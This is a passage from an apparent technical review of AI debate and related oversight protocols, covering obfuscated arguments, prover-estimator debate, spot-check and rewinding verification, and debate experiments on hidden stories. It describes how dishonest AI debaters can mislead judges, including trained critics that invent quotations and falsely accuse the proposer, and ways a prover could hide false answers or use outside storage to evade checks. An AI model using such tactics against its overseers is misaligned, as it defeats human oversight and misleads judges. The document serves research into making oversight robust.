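| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Rounds that narrow the debate to one contested claim |
| Changing the meaning of a phrase | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Making true claims that together mislead | An extra question in each round: given these claims, which answer is better? |
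| Returning to the same question endlessly | A small charge, taken from the debater's score, for choosing the next topic |
| Overstating probabilities | A score for the accuracy of each stated probability |

Human debaters can't be copied, so the debates used substitutes for cross-examination. In one version, the debate returns to the disputed statement whenever an answer surprises the opponent. In another, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate must answer for the debater.

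The last rule in the table matters for long arguments. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The scoring rule removes this advantage by heavily penalizing near-certainty about a claim that turns out to be false.

### An argument with a hidden flaw

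These rules did not help when the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but could not say where. In an early case, the question was which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that higher pressure in one pipe would push the water farther. The honest side was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

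A judge might have sided with the honest debater anyway, because the perpetual motion argument is simpler. But the judge would then have been weighing one whole argument against another, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano found that obfuscated arguments were a general problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and only a few are wrong. Neither debater knows which ones, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Irving and others had already raised this possibility in theory. The new finding was that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could produce one for every physics question they had studied.

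They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself, and the honest debater says yes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater reports the result of one and proves that the test is reliable by showing that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test identifies composite numbers correctly.

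The dishonest debater says no and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. If it could always choose the right claim to object to, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range that contains the smaller factor, which would take about a thousand choices.

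The dishonest debater can likewise insist that one step of the honest proof is wrong without being able to say which. As the debaters divide either argument further, they reach a small claim that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that the proof about the test is much easier to check than the claims about factors. The lack of a known error would then be good evidence for the honest proof but not for the dishonest argument. One commenter asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. That seems possible in this case, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

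A debater can make this kind of argument without intending to deceive. Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. A proposer that believes a wrong answer could offer a long argument for it, and the critic would have just as much trouble finding the mistake.

### What the judge sees

One debater tells the judge that a long argument is reliable enough to trust, and the other says it probably contains an error somewhere. Checking a few steps helps the judge very little. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and, if it is dishonest, exactly one is false. Ten randomly chosen steps from a dishonest argument will still all be correct 90% of the time. A judge who starts undecided and sees all ten pass should be only 53% confident that the argument is sound.

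The judge therefore needs a rule for arguments in which nobody has found a flaw. Under the 2019 rules, the judge treated such arguments as correct, so obfuscated arguments won. If the judge instead rejected any long argument that the opponent called flawed, a dishonest opponent could defeat every long honest argument. Under either rule, correct and incorrect arguments get the same verdict, so the reward gap is zero.

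The honest debater could escape this by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons this may fail. The claim may not be true, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from experience that it can't convey in a debate.

They also drew some of the physics arguments as trees. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the answers to the questions below it are supposed to establish the answer above. For dishonest arguments about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they saw no easier way to find the flaw than going through every point. Even at the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw.

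The trees for honest arguments were also large and fragile. Two had around 30 points each, although less than half of each had been expanded. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. Another, for a problem about three icebergs, had more than 20 points, and only one of its branches had been followed to the end. If the judge had ruled on one of those points, the honest debater would probably have lost and would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

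The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A logarithmic scoring rule can produce such a threshold. Suppose each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and the honest debater's "roughly 100%" means 99.9%. If the claim is true, the honest debater beats an opponent who said 96% by log(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04. If the claim is false, the honest debater loses by log(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7. The honest debater therefore has the better expected score only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely to be true.

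Even if the judge is 99% sure of each point, that may not be enough for the whole argument. If a full tree has 60 points that must all be right, and errors are independent, the conclusion is only 55% likely to be true.

### The arithmetic of length

The table shows how quickly this problem grows when every step must be correct and errors are independent. In the last column, the argument contains exactly one false step.

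| Steps | Reliability each step needs for a 90% reliable conclusion | Reliability of the conclusion if each step is 99% reliable | Chance that ten random checks find the one false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.95% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.89% | 37% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.004% | 1% |

An honest debater with a 100-step argument must therefore convince the judge that each step is about 99.9% reliable.

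In the toy model from the background section, the critic's chance of raising a real flaw in a wrong answer, d, was 0.8. If d drops to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the reward gap shrinks from 0.67 to 0.04. If the critic also raises spurious objections as often to wrong answers whose real flaw it has missed as to correct answers, the gap is 0.085 for a 100-step argument, where d is 0.1, and ten times smaller, 0.0085, for a 1,000-step argument, where d is 0.01.

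The number of flaws matters as well as the number of steps. Barnes and colleagues describe a dispute about a large count in which the dishonest debater's total is slightly too high. Neither debater can count the large ranges exactly, so the honest debater has to guess which half contains the excess. Each guess leaves about half of the remaining errors behind. If the dispute continues for many more rounds than it takes to halve the errors down to one, it will probably end on a correct claim. With eight errors spread over 1,024 small ranges, random guesses lead to an error less than 1% of the time.

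Random checks work much better if a conclusion can still be right despite some mistakes in the argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps but its conclusion is wrong only if at least 20 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, ten random checks will find at least one error about 90% of the time. With d at 0.9, the original formula gives a reward gap of 0.76. But finding a real error would no longer prove that the conclusion was wrong, because an argument with a correct conclusion could contain a few errors. The judge would have to estimate how many errors there were.

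### What debaters with limited computation can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted only if random checking would expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. Debate may still help people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

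The limit depends on training computation because the debaters can spread their checks over many debates. Even if a critic catches a kind of error only once in a thousand debates, true answers score slightly higher on average, and enough training could pick up that gap. But the number of debates needed to distinguish a small gap from random variation grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If an argument becomes ten times longer and the gap ten times smaller, training needs about a hundred times as many debates.

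Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. These are the problems for which somebody can write out a proof of manageable length that a checker with access to random numbers can verify. MA is a large step down from PSPACE and NEXP, which debaters with unlimited computation could reach. It is close to NP, so most of what the back-and-forth of debate had seemed to add is lost.

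A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this was close to how one might run debate in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limitation. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computation to check every step, a model trained to imitate human judgement can read through both arguments, making a complicated debate unnecessary.

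### Knowledge without a short argument

Barnes and Christiano suggest that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate suits the first. They believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can bring a layperson to the same confidence with an argument whose steps the layperson can check.

A physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that one way of setting up a calculation tends to work and another tends to get messy. That experience is good evidence, but the physicist may have forgotten most of the problems, and the judge hasn't seen them. To defend the choice in a debate, the physicist would have to replace the intuition with an argument from simpler principles. That argument might be long and might not resemble the reasoning that led to the answer, so the physicist's expertise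 wouldn't help much in finding its errors.

A model could be in the same position. It might have learned concepts from data that quickly give it the right answer but don't help it find the flaw in an argument made of human concepts. Or it might be able to find any flaw in a particular kind of argument but have no way to convince the judge that it can. In both cases the model has the right answer, but debate doesn't reliably reward it for giving that answer.

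This is a serious limitation given the aim of the work. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people what those consequences are. Some of its expectations will come from patterns in its training data. Barnes and Christiano suggest that people may need ways to directly trust what a model has learned, instead of verifying each answer by debate.

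### Can judges recognise obfuscated arguments?

Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs that might help judges recognise and reject such arguments, but honest arguments showed both signs too. The RSA example encourages the hope that judges could learn to tell the difference, since its two arguments look very different.

An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater reached the answer, but an honest expert who relied on intuition must also construct a different argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step being right, as did the honest argument trees in the physics debates. A judge who rejected all such arguments would defeat obfuscation but reject many correct answers.

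Another suggestion was to let the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step. An expert may well find the argument suspicious, but that helps only if they can explain why to the judge, and the reason may again be an intuition formed by solving many problems.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol that rejects unstable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. It rejects both true and false arguments of this kind because it can't tell them apart. This supports the view that a judge cannot simply recognise obfuscation, at least in unstable arguments.

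The evidence from the physics debates is more limited. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest trees, the reply was that nobody had done this systematically. Someone new to the arguments might have found some of them. The examples show that these debaters got stuck, but they don't show that every equally capable debater would.

### Evidence from language models

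Researchers still regard obfuscated arguments as a central problem for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies them as the main way that a debate with limited computation could reach a different result than an examination of the whole argument would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists them as an unsolved problem, and the UK's AI Security Institute warns that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games.

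Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that training is likely to produce obfuscation in some settings, because it "emerged naturally" in the human experiments. That is some evidence, but the people in those experiments were deliberately looking for ways to beat the protocol. Training also searches for winning tactics, though it may find others before obfuscation. However, Barnes and Christiano discussed with commenters the possibility that models could be better than people at constructing obfuscated arguments.

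Recent training experiments have mostly shown simpler tactics. Kenton and colleagues found that critics trained on competition mathematics quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, they also invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. These critics exploited the judge by misleading it about errors that anyone could check, rather than struggling to find a flaw hidden in a long argument.

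The result is only weak evidence about longer arguments, because solutions to such problems are fairly short. It does resemble what Barnes and Christiano saw in free-form debates, where obfuscation was less clearly useful because the dishonest debater could already win by being ambiguous or changing the subject. Models may likewise gain little from obfuscated arguments until judges stop falling for simpler tricks. Some measures against those tricks could make flaws harder to expose. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to prevent the critic from exploiting the judge, and they acknowledge that this limit might stop the critic from explaining subtle errors.

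Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to the problem by training small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a version of the protocol designed to resist obfuscation. Neither side learned its role. In a sample debate, one model's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the other's probability estimates stayed near 50%. To save computation, Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow, which ruled out many cases where obfuscation might arise, and they did not measure obfuscation. The failed training shows that models can be hard to train on the protocol, but it does not show whether they would learn to hide flaws.

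A more direct test would need questions on which obfuscation is known to work. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to create such a dataset. The questions would have to require long arguments, and the judge would have to resist bluffing and emphatic language, or a dishonest debater could win without hiding a flaw.

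## Theorems for long arguments that are examined only in part

Obfuscated arguments win ordinary debates because the critic has to say where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with such arguments. In it, the critic only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and if these probabilities are wrong, the proposer has to show where. The debaters follow one path through the argument, so nobody has to write it out in full, whereas doubly-efficient debate requires a fully written argument.

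Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator.

### The rules

The corrected version works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
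2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the claim.
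4. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. After d rounds, a person judges the claim that remains. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for it, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to the dispute.

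Number the rounds downwards from d to 1, with the human judgement as round 0. In round k, the prover's payoff is

rᵏ × a × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and v is the verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The factor a is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The initial reward is r^(d+1). The estimator receives the negative of the prover's total.

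The number r equals 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round, and the final human judgement counts most. The earlier rounds only test the estimator for consistency.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and each of the four subclaims is that a different trial found a reduction. The rule is that the claim is true if at least three trials found one. All four did, so ρ is 2, which makes r ½. With one round followed by the human judgement, the three payoffs have weights of ¼, ½ and 1.

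The prover truthfully answers yes, but the estimator lies and gives a probability of 0.2. This cuts the prover's expected initial reward from 0.25 to 0.05. The prover says that 0.2 is too low and lists the four trials.

If the estimator now admits that all four trials found a reduction, the verdict is yes and the prover gains ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. The estimator could instead defend its lie by saying there is a 0.8 probability that two of the trials found nothing, and that it can't tell which two. The verdict is then yes 20% of the time, so the prover gains nothing on average in this round. But the estimator has now given each trial only a 0.6 probability of having found a reduction. The prover picks one trial and says that 0.6 is too low. A person reads that trial's report, and the prover gains 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4.

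| Estimator's strategy | Initial reward | Consistency check | Human judgement | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lies about the drug, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Lies about both | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The estimator loses 0.2 by lying in either case. In general, if its first probability is wrong by e, it loses at least (rᵈ − r^(d+1)) × e overall, however it spreads the error over later rounds.

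### Why a prover loses when it cannot find its own flaw

Now suppose the prover makes the false claim from the RSA example, that a large composite number is prime. It divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains the number's smallest factor. As before, both debaters know that the claim is false, but neither can find the factor. In ordinary debate the critic would have to guess which range contains it, and would be right one time in four.

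The estimator can give the main claim a probability of zero and say that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, each with equal probability, without picking one. The prover gains nothing in that round because these statements are consistent. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.75, and the prover must say that one of these figures is wrong. If it calls a figure too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, which averages to zero. Calling the figure too high also averages to zero.

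The estimator has to describe combinations of the four subclaims because their separate probabilities are not enough. If the subclaims were independent and each had a probability of 0.75, all four would be true 32% of the time. That would contradict the estimator's first answer, and the prover could exploit this.

The protocol requires the estimator to know roughly what the prover knows, though it doesn't have to solve problems that neither can solve. In the example, a prover that knew which range held the factor could call that range's 0.75 too high and gain 0.75, even though its main claim was false. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain summary of the work, asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, which in practice means making them the same model or similar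 ones.

### Stability

An honest prover can count on its reward only if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the estimator's distribution gets the claim wrong with probability at most ρε whenever it gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose the estimator lowers the probability of each of 20 true subclaims from 1 to 0.98 and treats them as independent. If the claim requires all 20, its probability falls to 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If it requires only a majority, its probability stays close to 1, because at least ten subclaims would have to be false, which is very unlikely at 2% each.

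The estimator can do more damage by choosing how the failures coincide. For the claim that needs all 20 subclaims, its best choice is failures that never overlap. The chance that some subclaim fails is then 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so ρ is 20. To overturn the majority, it must make ten subclaims fail together, which it can do with a probability of at most 0.04, so ρ is 2. The size of the majority also affects ρ. If only 15 of the 20 subclaims are true, five failures are enough to remove the majority and ρ rises to 3. If only 11 are true, one failure is enough and ρ is 11.

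The July 2026 correction replaced the first preprint's conditional probabilities, which give the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the subclaims before it, with marginal probabilities, which take each subclaim alone. The errors in the two can differ greatly. Suppose all 20 subclaims are true, but the estimator gives a probability of 0.98 that they are all true and 0.02 that they are all false. Each marginal probability is wrong by only 0.02. But given a false answer to the first subclaim, the estimator gives the second no chance of being true, so that conditional probability is wrong by 1. A limit on marginal errors still permits correlated mistakes like this one, so an argument must withstand a wider range of errors to count as stable.

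The change affects how easily a prover can make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that voting over many independent pieces of evidence would make an argument stable, using a method that von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The proof used the original definition. With marginal probabilities, extra evidence for each link doesn't rescue a chain of 20 links that must all hold. The estimator can assign each link a probability of 0.02 that all its evidence is wrong, with no two of these failures occurring together. The chain then still fails with probability 0.4.

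A true but unstable argument receives almost no reward. Suppose the designer sets ρ to 2 and an honest prover offers a true chain of 20 links. The estimator can respond as it did to the false claim about the prime, by treating exactly one link as broken and every link as equally likely to be the broken one. Each link then has a probability of 0.95. The prover picks one, a person confirms it, and the prover gains 0.05 in total, compared with 0.25 for a stable argument. If each link is itself a chain of 20 links, the prover gains 0.0025 instead of 0.125. An obfuscated false argument receives zero, so the reward hardly distinguishes it from a true but unstable one.

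This makes debate less useful, but not less safe in the sense of rewarding more wrong answers. The designer could accept the chain by setting ρ to 20, but the honest prover's reward would then shrink very quickly with depth:

| Depth | Steps in the full argument | Honest reward if ρ = 2 | Honest reward if ρ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/4 | 1/400 |
| 2 | 400 | 1/8 | 1/8,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1/16 | 1/160,000 |
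| 4 | 160,000 | 1/32 | 1/3,200,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare these rewards with ordinary recursive debate in which the critic picks subclaims at random. That critic finds a single flaw on average once in qᵈ debates. The new protocol is no better than this for a chain, where ρ equals q, but its advantage grows with every level for a stable argument.

### Completeness, soundness and the order of play

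Two guarantees describe what training could achieve. Completeness says that honesty pays:

- Suppose that on all but a fraction γ of questions, the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that might come up. Suppose also that on all but a fraction γ, the decomposition is ρ-stable. Then some prover strategy earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, against any estimator, however much computation the estimator has.

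Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn:

- For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation.

Soundness holds even when arguments are unstable and no one can answer the subclaims. A prover that is always wrong earns at most η on average, while an honest prover with stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions. The difference serves as the reward gap, measured in payoffs instead of acceptance rates.

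The order of play matters because the estimator in the soundness theorem depends on the prover's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The prover leads, choosing the strategy that earns it the most reward given that the estimator will respond as well as it can. The prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly (more than 95% when ε is 1%) if the assumptions fail rarely enough that the honest prover loses at most a fraction 2ε of its reward, η is at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and each player's payoff is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best. To train towards such an equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

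Trainers can also use the theory to check whether training has worked. If the estimator is close to its best response, the prover's average payoff can be near 1/ρ^(d+1) only if it answers nearly every question correctly. A low payoff could mean that the prover is lying or that it has only unstable arguments.

The honest prover must be able to answer any subclaim, but it deals with only a few in a single debate. With 20 subclaims per level and four levels, it considers 80 subclaims in an argument of 160,000 steps. The estimator does more work, since its size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and it may consult the prover at every step of its computation. Each added level makes the argument 20 times longer and multiplies 1/η² by at least ρ², because η must be smaller than the honest reward. That minimum factor is 4 for a stable argument with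 ρ = 2 and 400 for a chain of 20 links at each level.

The term 2^(3q) comes from listing every combination of subclaims. With 20 subclaims it is about 10¹⁸, so in practice each claim could have only a few. But small groups of subclaims can't be very stable. A rule that requires three of four subclaims has ρ = 2, so the estimator's work grows fourfold with each level, as fast as the argument. With a majority rule over nine subclaims, the work grows about 3.2-fold per level while the argument grows ninefold, but 2^(3q) is already about 134 million. These are upper bounds on the work, and a trained estimator might need much less.

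To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by gradual correction. It starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever the prover's strategy yields a test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to pass that test. After roughly 2^q/δ² corrections, no such test can detect an error larger than δ. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on a hard problem. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists but leaves open whether training would find one, and Guan and Hou's attempt with small language models did not find one.

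### How much this changes

Barnes, who led the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should be "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem". Barnes thought the difficulty had always been completeness, meaning telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones instead of rejecting both. Barnes did not think the protocol distinguished the two in the original examples.

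Barnes also pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right. The corrected version gives such arguments a high ρ instead of excluding them outright, but the table above shows that the result is much the same. The objection therefore seems right for the physics arguments, which depended on long chains of reasoning. Still, unlike a blanket refusal to trust long arguments, the protocol rewards true answers that have stable support, and it does so without requiring the judge to recognise obfuscation.

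How much this helps depends on how often people can find stable arguments. Barnes suggested that the honest physics debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof but the judge would not, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for such a judgement.

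Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether stability is necessary. They hope that most claims are either mathematical, so that debaters could prove them in a formal language such as Lean, or empirical with several independent sources of support. Human error is another open problem. If people consistently underrate claims that sound negative, a prover can choose subclaims that exploit this bias. The estimator must then be inconsistent with either the human judge or its own earlier probabilities. Irving answered that even examining the whole argument has to be safe despite such biases before a quicker version can be.

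They also saw the average-case guarantee as a limitation. The payoffs favour correct answers on average, but the outcome of a particular debate may not show who was right. They suspected that this was unavoidable, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler protocol with a worst-case guarantee, which holds for each question separately. It also restores a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what its opponent does. It covers exactly the same stable problems, so it does not answer Barnes's objection.

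### One prover and a few spot checks

All of these protocols need a second AI that argues well against the first. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one can rely on having such an opponent, so they study how a judge could check a single untrusted prover. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. This slightly overstates the assumption, since debate is meant to make truthfulness the winning strategy, but the guarantees do fail if training doesn't produce an opponent that exposes lies.

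No efficient method can work for every argument that depends on human answers. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in 2025 for computations that consult a black box. If the result depends on every answer and nothing about the answers is predictable, the judge has to check them all. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that researchers had so far avoided this limit by assuming either an honest opponent or a robust computation.

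A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. Robustness resembles stability, but it is defined by the fraction of wrong answers across the whole argument, while stability limits how much an error can grow from one level to the next.

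In one protocol devised by Chen and colleagues, the prover first carries out the whole computation, predicting every human answer, and commits to the record with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that it can't feasibly match to a different record. It next proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. The judge then picks a few entries at random and asks people those questions. A wrong result would require more than a fraction ε of the answers to be false, so about 1/ε checks will probably expose one. If ε is 0.1, 18 checks will miss every false answer at most 15% of the time.

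### Rewinding

The hash stops the prover from changing its record after the judge reveals what it will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by controlling the prover's memory instead. The judge saves the prover's state once the record is complete and restores that state before asking for each entry. The prover has no memory of the judge's other questions, so its answers must all come from one fixed record. Cross-examination relies on the same idea, but there an opponent asks the questions.

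If the computation is robust, an honest prover always convinces the judge of a correct result, while a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computation, convinces the judge of a wrong result with probability at most 1/3. If the verdict were used as a reward, the reward gap between them would be at least 2/3. Repeating the check 26 times and requiring it to pass every time reduces the chance of accepting a wrong result to below one in a trillion.

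The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The computation includes ℓ questions, arranged in h levels so that each depends only on answers from earlier levels. D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and n and m are the lengths of the input and output.

| Protocol | Further assumption | Questions to people | Judge's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover, no cryptography | Robust computation | h/ε | h(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
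| One prover, with cryptography | Robust computation; prover can't break the cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| One prover, structured answers | Answers follow a simple polynomial; prover can't break the cryptography | 1 | n |
| Rewinding | Robust computation; judge can restore all of the prover's memory | 1/ε | 1/ε + n + m |

In the first row, the judge's work still grows with the length of the argument. With a million questions on one level, D at 20 and ε at 0.1, the term εℓD is two million, more than the number of questions. The judge can reduce this term by assuming less robustness than the computation has. The best choice of ε brings the judge's computation down to about 9,000 steps, but people must then answer about 4,500 questions.

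The third row needs only one question because two different simple polynomials agree at very few points, so one random point usually reveals a false record. Chen and colleagues suggest this method might suit a database, which one can convert into a polynomial. It seems unlikely to apply to human judgement, since a random point of the polynomial would not correspond to a question anyone could answer.

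Rewinding avoids both the growth in the first row and the cryptography in the second, but the judge must first read a description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to the computation's size. The judge can reuse this work for other inputs. Guan and colleagues are wary of cryptography partly because AI is putting its unproven assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results hold.

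Robustness determines whether the number of questions the judge must ask stays small as arguments get longer. If a fixed share of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result, that number hardly grows with length. But if a conclusion needs all of its 1,000 supporting answers, a single false one is enough to reverse it, so ε must be below 1/1,000 and the judge has to ask all 1,000 questions.

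In these protocols, a dishonest prover can win if the judge wrongly assumes that the computation is robust. For example, if the judge assumes that the chain of 1,000 answers is robust with ε at 0.1 and checks only 18 entries, a prover with one false answer escapes detection more than 98% of the time. The judge therefore needs good evidence of robustness before relying on these protocols. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, an honest prover loses its reward if its argument is unstable.

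Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against people's random mistakes, but a prover can choose where to put its false answers. If five people answer each of the 1,000 questions, the prover can reverse one majority, and therefore the conclusion, by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers.

Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee also fails if the prover has outside storage that the judge does not rewind. A model whose full state the judge controls could meet this condition, but an agent that can write to shared files or contact other agents could meet it only if the judge could rewind those files and agents too.

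Guan and colleagues measured how much work rewinding takes, using the judge from Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. The computation ran the judge on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the judge recognised a given digit. They increased the number of sets from 256 to about 67 million. At every size, the checker queried the judge only 74 to 80 times and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. At the largest size, checking took 12% as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 59 times as long.

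They chose images for which the vote was fairly robust, and they acknowledge that, for a simple majority, the checker could have sampled about as many views itself without a prover. The experiment therefore measures the resources required and does not test whether real arguments are robust.

In these protocols, as in doubly-efficient debate, the judge examines only a small part of the argument, but the prover must still work through all of it in a form that people could check. Prover-estimator debate lets the prover skip most of the argument, as long as it can answer whichever subclaims come up and its argument is stable.

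## Tests of truthful and untruthful advocates without training

The theorems assume a judge who recognises the truth once the debate has narrowed to something small enough to check. Experiments with fixed debaters test whether real judges side with the true answer in ordinary debates. The debaters are people or existing AI models, and they are not trained on the verdicts. In most of these experiments, "the truthful debater" means the one the researchers assigned to argue for the correct answer.

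### Stories the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. The answers are in the text, so researchers can create experts and non-experts by deciding who may read it.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and then two-turn debates. The judges could skim the story within a time limit, and the debates did not make them more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates and hid the story from the judges. With human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote what the other side leaves out.

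In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not see. AI judges were right 48% of the time unaided and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges were right 60% and 88% of the time. Every debate had one correct side and one wrong side, so with human judges the correct side won 88% of the time and the wrong side 12%, a reward gap of 0.76.

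Hidden stories suit debate well because the debaters can support their claims with quotations that the judge hasn't seen but knows to be genuine. In the toy model from the background section, verified quotations raise the judge's chance of believing a real flaw (h) more than its chance of believing an invented one (g). The necessary argument is also usually short, since one or two passages may settle the question. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on harder questions, or on those that draw on a large body of knowledge. Some arguments might be too complex for the judge to follow, so that the debate ends in a stalemate.

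### When the judge sees what the debaters see

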